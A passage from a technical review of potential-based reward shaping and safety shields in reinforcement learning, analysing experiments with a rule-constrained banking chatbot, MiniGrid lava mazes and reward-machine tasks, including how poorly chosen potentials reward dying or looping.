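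The symbolic goal is area1 ∧ area2 ∧ area3 ∧ area4. An agent cannot be in four areas at once, so each label presumably means that the agent has already visited that area. The abstraction is exact, so the potential reflects progress at every step.

The agents used tabular Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.2 and γ = 0.95. Each trained for 10,000 episodes, while its share of random actions fell from 20% to 1%. Den Hengst repeated the training with ten random seeds and compared three settings of c, the reward for one unit of progress. One agent estimated c during training, and the other two used fixed values of 0.00001 and 2. Den Hengst used the reward and the number of actions in a safe tour to calculate the true average cost of a game transition, which was about 0.008. For a reward of 1, that corresponds to a tour of 125 actions.

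All three shaped agents learned short tours much sooner than the shielded and unshielded agents without shaping, though both of these also eventually reached optimal behaviour. The two fixed values did about equally well, and both did better than the online estimate.

### Why a wrong c did no harm in the grid

The two fixed values did equally well even though one is 200,000 times the other. Den Hengst explains that the size of the shaping reward has little effect on which action a tabular learner of this kind selects. This claim can be made exact for the early part of training.

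Suppose the Q-table starts at zero. Until the agent first completes the tour, its only rewards are the shaping rewards, which are proportional to c. Each Q-learning update preserves this proportion, so every entry for c = 2 is 200,000 times the corresponding entry for c = 0.00001. Except when it acts randomly, the agent chooses the action with the largest entry. Given the same random numbers, the two agents would therefore take the same actions until they first complete the tour.

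The agent that estimates c is at a disadvantage in this phase. Den Hengst says it needs a short period to find a suitable value. This is probably because the estimate is an average of real rewards, which are all zero before the first success. Unless the designer shifts the rewards beforehand, c is also zero until then, and the agent gets no guidance.

The size of c does matter after the first success. If the tour takes 125 steps, c = 2 gives a potential of 248 just before the end, although the real reward is only 1. With the potential reset to zero at the end of the episode, the agent would earn 1 − 248 = −247 on the last step, so finishing once would make it less likely to finish again, as in the car park with c = 1.

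Den Hengst's pseudocode omits the reset. If the experiment followed the pseudocode, the agent never received this penalty. The apparent robustness to c may therefore depend on the omission, and an agent with the reset could do much worse with c = 2.

With positive potentials and γ = 0.95, a forward step earns a negative shaping reward after about 20 steps of progress, which would affect most of the 125-step tour. But the agents learned quickly, probably because a robot in a grid has only four moves to try in each cell, and the forward one still loses the least.

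### A chatbot with six rules

The banking task builds on *Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Dialogue Management* by den Hengst, Hoogendoorn and colleagues (2019). They wrote a catalogue of 14 financial products and adapted a customer simulator. Half of the simulated customers are laypeople, who can state only simple requirements, such as the purpose of the product. The rest are experts, who also care about details such as the minimum duration or the largest principal.

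In each turn the chatbot chooses one of 38 actions. Its state consists of 136 true-or-false features that describe the conversation so far and what the customer seems to want. That allows about 9 × 10^40 states, so the agent estimates its Q-values with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network trained on stored experiences. The reward is −1 for each turn, plus 20 at the end if the conversation meets the customer's need.

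For the new experiment, den Hengst took every statement about dealings between a bank and its customers from a real regulatory document. Two domain experts helped turn these statements into six rules in temporal logic. Three of them are:

- After recommending a product, the chatbot may only explain the expected result or recommend again until the customer indicates that they understand: G(rec → ((e ∨ rec) W ue)).
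- After disclosing the customer's profile, it may not recommend anything until the customer has verified the profile: G(dsp → (¬rec W vp)).
- It may not recommend anything until it has explained why it needs to analyse the customer's profile: ¬rec W ena.

Another rule forbids products that deviate from the customer's risk profile until the customer confirms that they want one. The last two forbid any recommendation until the chatbot has obtained the customer's objective and disclosed the profile. Together the rules use only nine labels, so the safety game does not need most of the 136 features.

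The symbolic goal is "rec", meaning that the chatbot makes a recommendation. It does not require the product to suit the customer, so the chatbot has to learn from the real reward which products are suitable.

Den Hengst trained agents under eight conditions: without shaping, with c estimated online, with c = 1 and with c = 8, each with and without a shield. In each condition, five agents with different random seeds trained on 30,000 dialogues. After every 1,000 dialogues, den Hengst tested them on 500 more.

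### An accuracy of zero

The main results are averages over the test dialogues, presumably with all six rules in force. Accuracy is the share of dialogues in which the customer got what they needed.

| Agent | Accuracy | Reward | Turns | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, no shaping | 65.84% | 5.43 | 7.73 | 80.16% |
| No shield, shaping | 79.60% | 6.43 | 9.49 | 74.00% |
| Shield, no shaping | 0.00% | −11.93 | 11.93 | 0% |
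| Shield, shaping | 79.16% | 5.82 | 10.01 | 0% |

The shielded agent without shaping never gave a customer what they needed, while the agent with shaping succeeded in 79% of dialogues under the same shield. The task is therefore possible within the rules, and the unshaped agent evidently failed to find, or to learn from, the sequence of actions that leads to a permitted recommendation.

A rough calculation shows how that can happen. The chatbot has to disclose the profile and explain the need for analysis before recommending anything. If each of these is one action out of 38, ten random turns include both about 5% of the time. But the agents acted at random in only 30% of turns at the start of training, and in 5% by the end. Otherwise they followed their Q-values, which gave little guidance to an agent that had only lost a point per turn. Success also requires the customer to verify the profile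 and the recommendation to be right.

All the agents used the same learning settings, which den Hengst chose by a grid search. A shielded agent with different settings, especially one that explored more, might have scored above zero. The result shows that a shield can make a task much harder to learn, but it is weak evidence that only shaping can solve the problem.

Shields have the opposite effect in many other tasks. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent on a slippery grid gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for slipping into lava, and the shielded agents reached high rewards early in training. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) suggests that shields can help when rewards are rare because they make episodes longer, which gives the agent more time to find the reward. In the banking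 task, the shield blocks the action that earns the reward, and longer dialogues only add penalties.

Shaping also raised the accuracy of the agent without a shield by almost 14 percentage points. The potential rewards the agent for preparing before it recommends, so it probably learns more about the customer first, and its dialogues were 1.8 turns longer. Its violations fell only from about 80% to 74%, so shaping does not replace a shield.

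### Adding rules one by one

Den Hengst also tested the six rules separately and ranked them by how often random behaviour succeeded under each. The rule about explaining a recommendation was the hardest, perhaps because a chatbot that recommends too early can no longer ask questions. Den Hengst then combined the rules, starting with the two hardest and adding the next hardest one at a time until all six applied.

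With shaping, the shielded agent did about as well as the unshielded baseline throughout. It did at least as well as the shielded agent without shaping, and this advantage grew as den Hengst added rules.

The formulas suggest why. The three hardest rules all allow the chatbot to recommend an ordinary product in its first turn. Unless the abstraction rules this out, the distance to the goal "rec" is 1 from the start, so there is no progress for the potential to reward. The last two rules in the sequence, which require the chatbot to disclose the profile and explain the analysis, each add an action to the shortest permitted dialogue. With all six rules, that dialogue has at least three steps: disclose, explain and recommend.

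If this is right, the number of rules matters less than whether they lengthen the route to the goal. The experiment always added the rules in the same order, so it cannot separate these effects. Den Hengst and colleagues say it is an open question why some rules have a large effect and whether a designer could identify them beforehand. Comparing the distance to the goal with and without each rule would be a simple first test, but it would miss the difficulty caused by the explanation rule, which hinders a random agent without lengthening the route.

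### The size of c with a neural network

For the chatbot, den Hengst chose c = 1 as an underestimate, because each turn carries a penalty of 1 and only some turns advance the safety game. Den Hengst based the overestimate, c = 8, on the roughly seven turns a trained agent without rules needs for a whole dialogue. The two values led to similar final rewards, accuracies and dialogue lengths, but the agents with c = 8 reached high rewards sooner.

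The analysis by Müller and Kudenko helps explain the difference. If the network's estimates start near zero, the agent favours repeating a step only if its shaped reward is positive. With c = 1, the shaped reward for the first unit of progress is −1 + γ, which is slightly below zero because the bonus is smaller than the penalty for the turn. With c = 8, it is 8γ − 1, or almost 7 if γ is close to 1.

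The choice of c matters sooner for the chatbot than in the grid world, where proportionality makes it almost irrelevant early on. The chatbot receives a real reward of −1 from its first turn, and a shaping reward that is too small has little effect next to this penalty. Dividing the largest reward by the start distance of three steps would give c = 20/3, or about 6.7, which is close to the better of the two fixed values. But these values differ only by a factor of eight, so the test does not show how a network performs when c is badly wrong.

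### The price of safety

Den Hengst concludes that combining learning with symbolic reasoning can make reinforcement learning safe with a negligible loss of performance. On their poster, den Hengst and colleagues go further and write that the algorithm "nullifies costs for being safe".

The fairest measure of the shield's effect on performance is the difference between the two shaped agents, because they differ only in the shield. The shield lowered accuracy by 0.44 percentage points and reward by 0.61. With only five seeds, the 95% confidence interval for each average reward is almost ±2. If the two averages are independent, the true effect on reward could range from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 3.4, which is more than half of what the unshielded agent earned. The accuracy figures are more precise and make a loss of more than about 4 percentage points unlikely. The claim that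 the shield reduces performance only negligibly therefore has good support for accuracy but much weaker support for reward.

The shielded, shaped agent earned slightly more reward than the ordinary baseline, so safety appears not to have reduced reward. Its accuracy was 13 points higher, which added about 2.7 to its reward and more than offset the 2.3 extra turns in its dialogues. But the baseline may be weak. In 2019, den Hengst and colleagues trained ordinary DQN agents on the same product catalogue for only 4,000 dialogues. Their average rewards ranged from 3.7 to 10.7 across six versions of the task, and five of the six exceeded the 5.43 that the later baseline reached after 30,000 dialogues. The learning settings and possibly the simulated customers differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that an agent without rules could do considerably better than this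 baseline.

The experiments also don't show how much the shortest-path distances contribute, because no other potential was tested. A simpler potential that gives a fixed bonus for each required step, in any order, might have fixed the shielded chatbot too. The chatbot's only goal was "rec", so the claim that the method tolerates a wrong goal is supported only by theory.

Results from a related method give some reason for caution. In the *RECREG* (2026) experiments, potentials that a program derived from an automaton made learning less stable in a grid world with bombs, and one type of agent learned a safe policy that earned no reward.

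The banking task used simulated customers, which affects the safety result as well as the rewards. The original simulator drew on real conversations, but den Hengst and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that the behaviour they added for laypeople and experts was not based on real data. A real chatbot would also have to recognize from a customer's words when they have understood an explanation or verified a profile. The shield assumes these labels are correct. Den Hengst notes that a fully accurate labelling function may not always be available, and without one the agent could not reliably track the state of the safety game. If the chatbot mistook a polite "I see" for understanding, it could break the first rule without recording a violation.

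## Shortest-path and straight-line potentials in a lava maze

Den Hengst's experiments compared shortest-path potentials only with no potential, so they could not show whether the search for shortest paths is worthwhile. A designer could instead use the straight-line distance to the goal, which needs no map of the obstacles. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared the two distances in MiniGrid. None of their agents had a shield, so their study also measures how shaping alone affects the risk of dying during training.

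### Two ways to measure the distance

They used both LavaCrossing, the lava maze described earlier, and SimpleCrossing, which has a wall in place of the lava. The wall makes the task much easier, according to *Crossing*, the Farama Foundation's official description of these mazes.

The border of the 9 × 9 grid is solid wall, which leaves 7 × 7 cells to move in. The start is in the top left corner and the goal is in the bottom right. Every episode takes place in a newly generated maze, so the agent cannot memorize one route. It can turn left, turn right or move forward. It sees only a square of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells and has no memory, so it forgets the gap once it is out of view.

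The two potentials are:

- **Shortest path:** Φ(s) = −b/B, where b is the number of cells on the shortest route to the goal around lava and walls, found by breadth-first search.
- **Straight line:** Φ(s) = −d/D, where d is the straight-line distance to the goal.

B and D are the values of b and d at the start, so both potentials rise from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. With a single gap, B is always 12, because the agent can reach the goal through the gap by moving only right and down. D is √72, about 8.5. The training program computes both potentials from the agent's true position, which the agent never sees, and the agent doesn't need the potentials after training.

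Suppose lava fills column 4 except for a gap in row 2. On the start's side of the lava, the cell closest to the goal in a straight line is at the bottom of column 3, in the corner between the lava and the outer wall. Its straight-line potential is −0.47, compared with −0.75 for the cell beside the gap. An agent that follows this potential walks into the corner and must then walk five cells toward lower potential to reach the cell beside the gap. By shortest path, the corner is 14 steps from the goal and has a potential of −1.17, while the cell beside the gap is 9 steps away and has a potential of −0.75. The agent therefore earns a bonus for leaving the corner when the potential uses shortest-path distance.

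Earlier studies had found that distances around obstacles, including Dijkstra distances for drones, work better than straight-line distances. But as Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out, most did not use the exact shaping formula, so it was hard to separate the effect of the distance from that of the reward's form.

Their agents learned with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that trains a policy together with a critic, which estimates future return. PPO makes an action more likely if it led to a higher return than the critic estimated, and limits how much each update can change the policy. The study has ten runs with different random seeds for each of 16 combinations of maze, view and reward, for a total of 160 runs of 3 million steps each. Khabibullaev and Dandekar preregistered each experiment, choosing its settings, measures and main statistical tests before running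 it.

### Finding the gap

Every 20,000 steps, they tested each agent on 20 mazes it had not trained on. Their main measure is the area under the resulting success curve, which is roughly the average success rate over training. It ranges from 0, for an agent that never succeeds, to 1, for an agent that succeeds on every maze in every test.

These are the averages in LavaCrossing. "Early deaths" is the share of training episodes in the first 500,000 steps that ended in lava.

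| View | Potential | Area under success curve | Final success | Runs that never learned | Early deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | None | 0.56 | 76% | 1 of 10 | 22.5% |
| 7 × 7 | Straight line | 0.45 | 61% | 3 of 10 | 53.3% |
| 7 × 7 | Shortest path | 0.84 | 93% | 0 of 10 | 28.9% |
| 5 × 5 | None | 0.44 | 71% | 2 of 10 | 18.7% |
| 5 × 5 | Straight line | 0.45 | 71% | 1 of 10 | 58.2% |
| 5 × 5 | Shortest path | 0.79 | 89% | 0 of 10 | 43.0% |

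With the large view, the shortest-path potential beat the straight-line potential by 0.39 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.60, p = 0.014) and training without shaping by 0.27 (0.09 to 0.48, p = 0.0499). The second p-value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence for an advantage over no shaping is stronger with the small view, where the lead was 0.35 (0.18 to 0.54, p = 0.007). Khabibullaev and Dandekar computed each p-value by comparing the observed difference with those from every possible way of splitting the 20 runs into two groups of ten, then correcting for the number of tests.

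The straight-line potential made no detectable difference with either view, but the intervals are wide. With the large view, the interval runs from −0.39 to +0.16, so the potential could have been considerably harmful or somewhat helpful.

Unshaped agents fail mainly by running out of time. In the first 50,000 steps with the large view, 61% of their episodes ended in lava, but after about 100,000 steps most failures were timeouts. In the five runs that Khabibullaev and Dandekar examined at the end of training, the agents died in 1.8% of episodes and ran out of time in 22.2%. In 88% of the timeouts, the agent had never crossed the lava line. When the same agents always took their most probable action, they never died, but they got stuck in a loop and timed out in 38% of episodes.

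The shortest-path potential helps agents that have learned to stay out of the lava but cannot find the gap. With the large view, agents trained on this potential timed out without crossing in 6.1% of episodes, compared with 23.1% for those trained on straight-line distance. They also spent 9.3% of their steps going back to places they had already visited, compared with 29.9% for the straight-line agents.

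The two shaped conditions differ only in how they measure distance, so the experiment shows that accounting for obstacles can by itself make learning much more reliable. It doesn't show how large the advantage would be elsewhere, because it used only two small mazes and one algorithm with default settings. The advantage probably grows with the number of barriers and shrinks in an open room, where the two distances are mostly the same.

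An accurate potential doesn't guarantee a gain with PPO either. In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026), PPO agents learned to play a simulated broker in a trading game. The game's solution is known, so the potential could be set to the exact optimal value of each state. Shaping improved the average payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and helped in three of five pairs of runs. With so few runs, the result is compatible with a large gain or a substantial loss.

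### A reward for stepping into lava

The same potentials raised the death rate early in training. Straight-line distances more than doubled the unshaped rate with the large view and about tripled it with the small view, an increase of 39 percentage points in the latter case (interval 30 to 48). Deaths were also more common with shortest-path distances, but with the large view the rate rose only from 22.5% to 28.9%, which could be chance. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not preregister a test of the death rates, so these results are exploratory.

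The predicted cause also made the fatal step attractive in the 3 × 3 grid. Terminal states have potential zero and both potentials are negative everywhere else, so a step into lava earns a shaping reward of −Φ(s), which is largest far from the goal.

Take the maze with lava in column 4 and a gap in row 2, and put the agent in column 3, row 5, with lava directly to its right. The shortest route goes up to the gap and is 12 steps long. The straight-line distance is √20, about 4.5. With γ = 0.99, the agent earns these shaping rewards, assuming it already faces the right way:

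| Action | Shortest path | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on the spot | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Move up, towards the gap | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| Move down, away from the gap | −0.07 | 0.05 |
| Move right, into lava | 1.00 | 0.53 |

With shortest-path distances, the agent earns 12/12 = 1 for the fatal step and 0.99 · (−11/12) + 12/12 = 0.0925 for the best step, so it earns over ten times as much for dying as for making progress.

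As in the 3 × 3 grid, reaching the goal is still better than dying, because the discounted shaping rewards add up to the same total, here 1, in both cases. An agent that dies receives the rest of that total at once.

PPO has to learn this through its critic. An untrained critic estimates a return of about zero, so a step with an immediate reward of 1 does much better than the estimate, and PPO makes it more likely. A fully trained critic adds −Φ(s) to its estimate for every state. If the cell in the example is worth 0.5 in real reward, the critic estimates a return of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The fatal step returns only 1, which is 0.5 below that estimate. The incentive to enter lava should therefore fade as the critic learns.

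The agents' limited view makes this harder. The critic's input covers only a few cells around the agent, without its position in the maze, and many stretches of lava look alike. The critic can only learn an average bonus for these places, so lava can keep looking better than expected in cells unusually far from the goal. This may be why the early death rate with shortest-path distances was higher with the small view than with the large one.

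The terminal bonus does not explain why straight-line agents died more often than shortest-path agents. With lava in column 4, the bonus is about 0.81 for shortest-path distances and 0.62 for straight-line distances, averaged over all gap positions and all cells beside the lava on the start's side. By the bonus alone, the shortest-path agents should have died more often. More likely, they died less often because they soon found the gap, and successful episodes lower the share that ends in death. Straight-line agents stayed longer beside lava they could not get past.

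The death rate is also the share of episodes that end in death, so it doesn't show how many deaths occurred. In 500,000 steps, an agent that always runs out of time completes about 1,500 episodes, while one whose episodes last 20 steps completes 25,000. The number of crashes matters for a real robot, and it could differ between methods much more than the percentages do.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the straight-line potential by 1/D, about 0.12, in cells next to lava. This did not help. The success measure changed by only 0.02, and the early death rate was 56.3%. The formula suggests why. The agent receives a penalty for entering a cell beside the lava but recovers it on leaving, even if it leaves by stepping into the lava. The fatal step therefore earns 0.12 more than before. The change also makes the only way through less attractive, because the gap lies next to lava.

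*Reward Machines* (2020) describes the same side effect in a simulated office, where the agent would collect 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration. It explains that a designer can't give bad endings a lower potential because the guarantee for shaping requires the same potential at all terminal states. A designer who wants to discourage deaths can instead add a penalty for lava to the real reward. The penalty wouldn't change the best route in this maze, because that route never touches lava.

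*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a robot arm has to reach a goal without hitting pillars. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, the policy without an additional safety term ended up with a collision rate of 100%. Its reward is not potential-based and subtracts the distance from the goal at every step. Ending the episode early may therefore increase the total reward, which it never does in the lava maze.

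### A reward for standing still

Turning on the spot earned 0.01 in the table, although it brings the agent no closer to the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar separate this effect by splitting the shaping reward for an ordinary step into two parts:

F = [Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s').

The part in square brackets measures progress. The rest is a per-step term, which equals 0.01 · b/B for the shortest-path potential. The agent receives this term whatever it does, and the term is larger the farther the agent is from the goal.

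Discounting keeps this term harmless in theory. An agent that stays at the start for all 324 steps collects 3.24 in shaping rewards if one simply adds them up, but only 0.96 after discounting. Including the real reward, the comparison with an agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps looks like this:

| | Simple sum | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the start until time runs out | 3.24 | 0.96 |
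| Reach the goal in 20 steps | about 2.04 | about 1.78 |

The agent's task is to maximise the discounted sum, which favours the goal. But PPO works with estimates over short stretches of experience and rescales rewards by their typical size, so the per-step term might still affect what it learns.

This seems to have happened in some runs. In SimpleCrossing with the small view, 3 of the 10 shortest-path runs never learned the task, while all 10 unshaped runs did. In the three failed runs, almost all training episodes ran to the time limit, and the agents went round in loops in every test. Episodes in these runs earned a total undiscounted reward of 2.51 to 2.77 when they timed out, but only 2.11 to 2.14 when they reached the goal.

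Grześ recommends setting the potential to zero at the time limit, which would have given a looping agent a further bonus of b/B. Khabibullaev and Dandekar kept the ordinary potential at that point, and three runs still failed.

### Shifting the potential

Adding a constant k to the potential of every non-terminal state is a simple way to remove the bonus for standing still. This lowers the shaping reward for each ordinary step by k(1 − γ), and for a step into a terminal state by k. Differences in potential between non-terminal states stay the same.

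Müller and Kudenko studied such shifts as a way to match a potential to the learner's starting Q-values and to constant step rewards. In one of their grid worlds, every step has a reward of −1, the Q-values start at zero and γ is 0.95. A shift of −20 adds 0.05 · 20 = 1 to the reward for each ordinary step, which cancels the −1. But it adds 20 to the reward for the last step, wherever the episode ends. In some runs the agent learned very quickly, but in others it failed to learn within 250,000 steps because it kept returning to places where an earlier episode had timed out.

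Their analysis gives a range for the potential. If Q-values start at zero and only the goal brings a reward, every non-terminal state should satisfy

0 < Φ(s) < reward at the goal.

The lower limit ensures that the agent is penalized for ending the episode anywhere but at the goal. The upper limit, as in the car park, ensures that it is still rewarded for the last step to the goal. A potential of −b/B is below this range everywhere, so it rewards every kind of ending.

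To test whether the per-step term had caused the loops, Khabibullaev and Dandekar set k = 1, which gives Φ(s) = 1 − b/B. The agent is now penalized up to 0.01 per step for standing still when it is less than 12 steps from the goal. They ran this version ten times in SimpleCrossing with the small view. Two runs never learned the task. The agents looped about as often as with the unshifted potential, in 47% of test episodes compared with 41%, and the success measure was 0.61 compared with 0.65. They conclude that the per-step term alone does not explain the failures. Other possible causes are that the critic can't learn the potential from such a small view, or that PPO's rescaling of rewards distorts the shaping, but they did not test either.

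The shift also created a new problem by lowering the reward for reaching the goal. One step from the goal the potential is 11/12, so the last step earns the real reward minus 0.917. The real reward is 1 − 0.9t/324 for an agent that arrives after t steps, so the difference is positive only if t is below 30. A trained agent is that fast, but an agent that first reaches the goal by chance after 200 steps gets 0.44 − 0.92 = −0.48 for the final step. If the critic does not yet predict this, PPO makes the successful step less likely.

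Slow starts were slightly more common with the shift. After 500,000 steps, five of the ten shifted runs still reached the goal in fewer than 5% of training episodes, compared with three of the unshifted runs. With so few runs, the difference may be chance. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the per-step term, because the shift changed the reward at the goal much more than the reward for standing still.

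A smaller scale would avoid this. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) keeps the potential between 0 and 0.9 in tasks where the goal earns 1, so the final step always brings a gain. In MiniGrid the goal can earn as little as 0.1, so by the same reasoning the potential should stay below 0.1.

A shift could be more useful in the lava maze, where Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not try it. In the example with the agent beside the lava, adding 1 to the potential cuts the bonus for the fatal step from 1 to 0, while moving towards the gap still earns 0.08. Cells more than 12 steps from the goal would still have a negative potential, so the agent could earn a small bonus for dying there. Dividing b by the largest distance in the maze instead of the distance at the start would remove that bonus too.

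### A bonus without a charge for the way back

All the potentials so far charge the agent for moving away from the goal. To see how much this matters, Khabibullaev and Dandekar also trained agents with a bonus that leaves out the charge:

F = max(0, Φ(s') − Φ(s)).

They used the straight-line potential, so the agent received the same information about distance. The agent did not learn the task in any of the 20 runs, in either kind of maze.

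The agent can collect this bonus again and again by moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells. One round trip takes six actions, because the agent has to turn twice at each end, and earns up to 1/D, or about 0.118. Repeated without end, it has a discounted value of

0.118 / (1 − 0.99⁶) ≈ 2.0.

An agent that walks to the goal in 20 steps earns about 0.78 in discounted real reward and at most 1 in bonuses. Looping in the right place therefore earns more than reaching the goal. The bonus has changed which policy is best, and further training would not correct that.

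This simple loop would earn about 6.4 in bonuses over 324 steps, but the trained agents earned 11.0 to 11.5 in episodes that timed out. They had evidently found longer circuits, on which they spent a smaller share of their steps turning.

These agents also had the lowest early death rate in the lava maze, at 7.7%. An agent that spends its time collecting bonuses far from the goal seldom dies, so a low death rate alone is weak evidence that a method is good.

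### What a shield would change

A shield for this maze would only have to block forward steps into lava. Lava never moves and the agent can always turn on the spot, so every cell without lava is a safe state. With the shield, the agent could never collect the bonus for dying, whichever potential it used.

Carr and colleagues compared agents with and without a shield in six tasks with limited views. Averaged over these tasks, unshielded agents broke the safety rule in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, while shielded agents never did. They also tried a distance-based reward that was not potential-based. It sped up early learning, but it sometimes harmed final performance and seemed "to encourage risky exploration in unshielded settings". Shielded agents earned more than unshielded ones with this reward too.

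A shield might also reduce the need for a potential. If the agent stays where it is when the shield blocks a step, lava behaves like a wall, and the task becomes much like SimpleCrossing, where potentials brought no benefit. With the large view, the area under the success curve was 0.89 without shaping, 0.90 with straight-line distances and 0.88 with shortest-path distances. With the small view, it was 0.94, 0.82 and 0.65. The drop to 0.82 was statistically clear (p = 0.002), unlike the drop to 0.65 (p = 0.22), which comes from the three runs that never learned. The other seven averaged about 0.93, no better than the unshaped agents.

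Unshaped agents probably do well in SimpleCrossing because no mistake ends the episode, which gives them up to 324 steps to come across the gap. A shielded agent in the lava maze would have the same advantage. In a maze this small, the shield may be enough for the agent to learn the way, though a larger maze could be too big to explore by chance, and a shield can make the goal harder to reach, as it did for den Hengst's chatbot. Khabibullaev and Dandekar could test whether the shield is enough by adding shielded runs with and without the shortest-path potential.

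## Distances in task automata: reward machines and learned subgoals

The shortest-path potential in the lava maze came from a search over every cell of the grid. For a task with several steps, a designer can instead search a graph of the task, which often has fewer than ten states.

*Reward Machines* illustrates this with a simulated office of 12 × 9 cells. The agent has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. Its position alone does not show whether it already has the coffee, so a small automaton called a reward machine keeps track:

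- In state u0, the agent has no coffee. Reaching a coffee machine leads to u1.
- In state u1, it has coffee. Reaching the office ends the task with a reward of 1.
- In both states, stepping on a decoration ends the task with a reward of 0.

The learner sees both its position and the machine's state, which makes 108 × 2 = 216 combinations. But a search of the machine alone covers only two states and the endings, and it would be no larger for an office with a million cells or for a robot with continuous coordinates, where there are no cells to list.

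The reward machine grows with the task. If the agent can complete ten subgoals in any order, the machine needs 2^10 = 1,024 states to record which ones are done.

### Value iteration on a reward machine

*Reward Machines* computes potentials by treating the machine as a tiny MDP in which the agent can make any event happen at will. The value v of a state is the best available sum of the immediate reward and γ times the value of the next state. With γ = 0.9 and all values starting at zero, the calculation takes three passes:

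1. Delivering the coffee earns 1, so v(u1) becomes 1.
2. Fetching the coffee leads to u1, so v(u0) becomes 0.9 · 1 = 0.9.
3. Nothing changes, and the calculation stops.

If completing the task earns a reward of 1 and nothing else earns a reward, a state n events from completion has the value γ^(n−1). The values therefore contain the same information as shortest-path distances.

The natural choice of potential would be Φ = v, since a potential is a guess at how good a state is. *Reward Machines* uses Φ = −v, with zero for all endings. The sign matters a great deal for the shaping rewards, which are shown here without the real reward of 1 for delivery:

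| Event | Φ = −v | Φ = v |
|---|---|---|
| Wander without coffee | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Fetch the coffee | 0 | 0 |
| Wander with coffee | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Deliver the coffee | 1 | −1 |
| Break a decoration without coffee | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Break a decoration with coffee | 1 | −1 |

The shaping gives no net incentive to fetch the coffee, and in the short run it slightly favours wandering. According to *Reward Machines*, the negative sign encourages progress because wandering earns 0.10 per step with coffee and only 0.09 without it. But the agent earns nothing on the step when it fetches the coffee, so it gives up 0.09 there. With a discount factor of 0.9, wandering forever without coffee returns 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9, and fetching the coffee and then wandering forever returns the same amount, 0 + 0.9 · 0.10/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9.

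Shaping still helped in some experiments. In the office, with 60 runs, it improved both ordinary Q-learning and a variant that also updates its estimates for the machine states the agent was not in. It also improved both methods in a larger grid world based on Minecraft. But in both environments, shaping worsened the performance of a hierarchical learner that trains a separate policy for each transition of the machine. In the water world, where the agent is a ball that must touch moving coloured balls in a given order, shaping worsened every method when one network had to learn ten tasks.

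The starting values may explain part of this pattern. In the grid worlds, every entry in the Q-table started at 2, although no policy can earn more than 1. By Wiewiora's equivalence, adding the potential −v has the same effect as starting the entries at 1.1 without coffee and at 1.0 with it. These values are still optimistic but much closer to the true values, so the learner has less to correct. With Φ = v, the starting values would be 2.9 and 3.0, which are further from the true values than 2 is.

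In the water world the learner was a neural network, whose estimates usually start near zero. Adding the same potential is then like starting them at about −1, which is below the value of every policy, and starting that low can slow exploration badly. If this explanation is right, the gain in the grid worlds came mostly from lowering the starting values and had little to do with the order of the subgoals. A run with the potential set to −1 in every non-terminal state would test this.

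### Shortest and longest paths to completion

Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020), in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, count transitions directly. Their potential is

Φ(u) = |U| − d(u),

where |U| is the number of automaton states and d(u) is the distance from u to the accepting state, which marks the task as complete. They tried two distances, the shortest path and the longest path that visits no state twice.

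Their coffee automaton has four states: no coffee, coffee, accepting and rejecting. In some of their grids the coffee machine and the office share a cell, so the automaton also has a direct transition from "no coffee" to "accepting". The shortest path from the start therefore has length 1, and the longest has length 2. With γ = 0.99, this gives:

| | Shortest path | Longest path |
|---|---|---|
| Potential without coffee | 3 | 2 |
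| Potential with coffee | 3 | 3 |
| Potential when accepted | 4 | 4 |
| Reward for wandering without coffee | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Reward for fetching the coffee | −0.03 | 0.97 |
| Reward for delivering it | 0.96 | 0.96 |

If potentials are based on shortest-path distances in the automaton, fetching the coffee earns no more than a wasted step. This makes no sense in a grid where the coffee and the office are in different cells, because the agent cannot take the automaton's shortcut to the goal there. Potentials based on longest-path distances reward every stage. Longest paths can be very hard to compute in large graphs with loops, but these automata have no loops and at most eight states.

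Furelos-Blanco and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on sets of 50 random office grids, with 20 runs of 10,000 episodes. The agents learned faster with either potential than without shaping. The potential based on the longest path worked better than the one based on the shortest, except when the agent had to visit four places in a fixed order. That task has only one path, so the two distances are equal.

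The coffee task shows that the distances were not the only cause of faster learning. The shortest-path potential has the same value before and after the agent fetches the coffee, so it cannot guide the agent to the coffee, but it still sped up learning. A likely reason is the small penalty for each step, which pushes a learner whose Q-values start at zero towards actions it hasn't tried, as in the car park.

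The results were less favourable in other environments. In 39 × 39 grids, shaped agents started more slowly and overtook the others later. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues suggest that shaping encouraged more exploration, which takes longer in a large grid. In the water world, shaping made almost no difference over 50,000 episodes.

The distance-based potentials also penalize breaking a decoration, whereas those in *Reward Machines* reward it. The rejecting state has no path to completion, so its distance is infinite, and the program uses a large number such as 10^6 instead. Breaking a decoration then brings a penalty of about 990,000, compared with a bonus of 0.9 or 1 under Φ = −v. The penalty discourages the agent from repeating the mistake, but it breaks the rule that potentials must be equal at all endings. If moves could fail at random, a one-in-a-million risk of breaking a decoration would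 carry an expected penalty of about 1, as large as the reward for the delivery. A neural network might also handle such an extreme value badly. The water world tasks had no dead ends, so the experiments did not test this.

### Counting subgoals instead of steps

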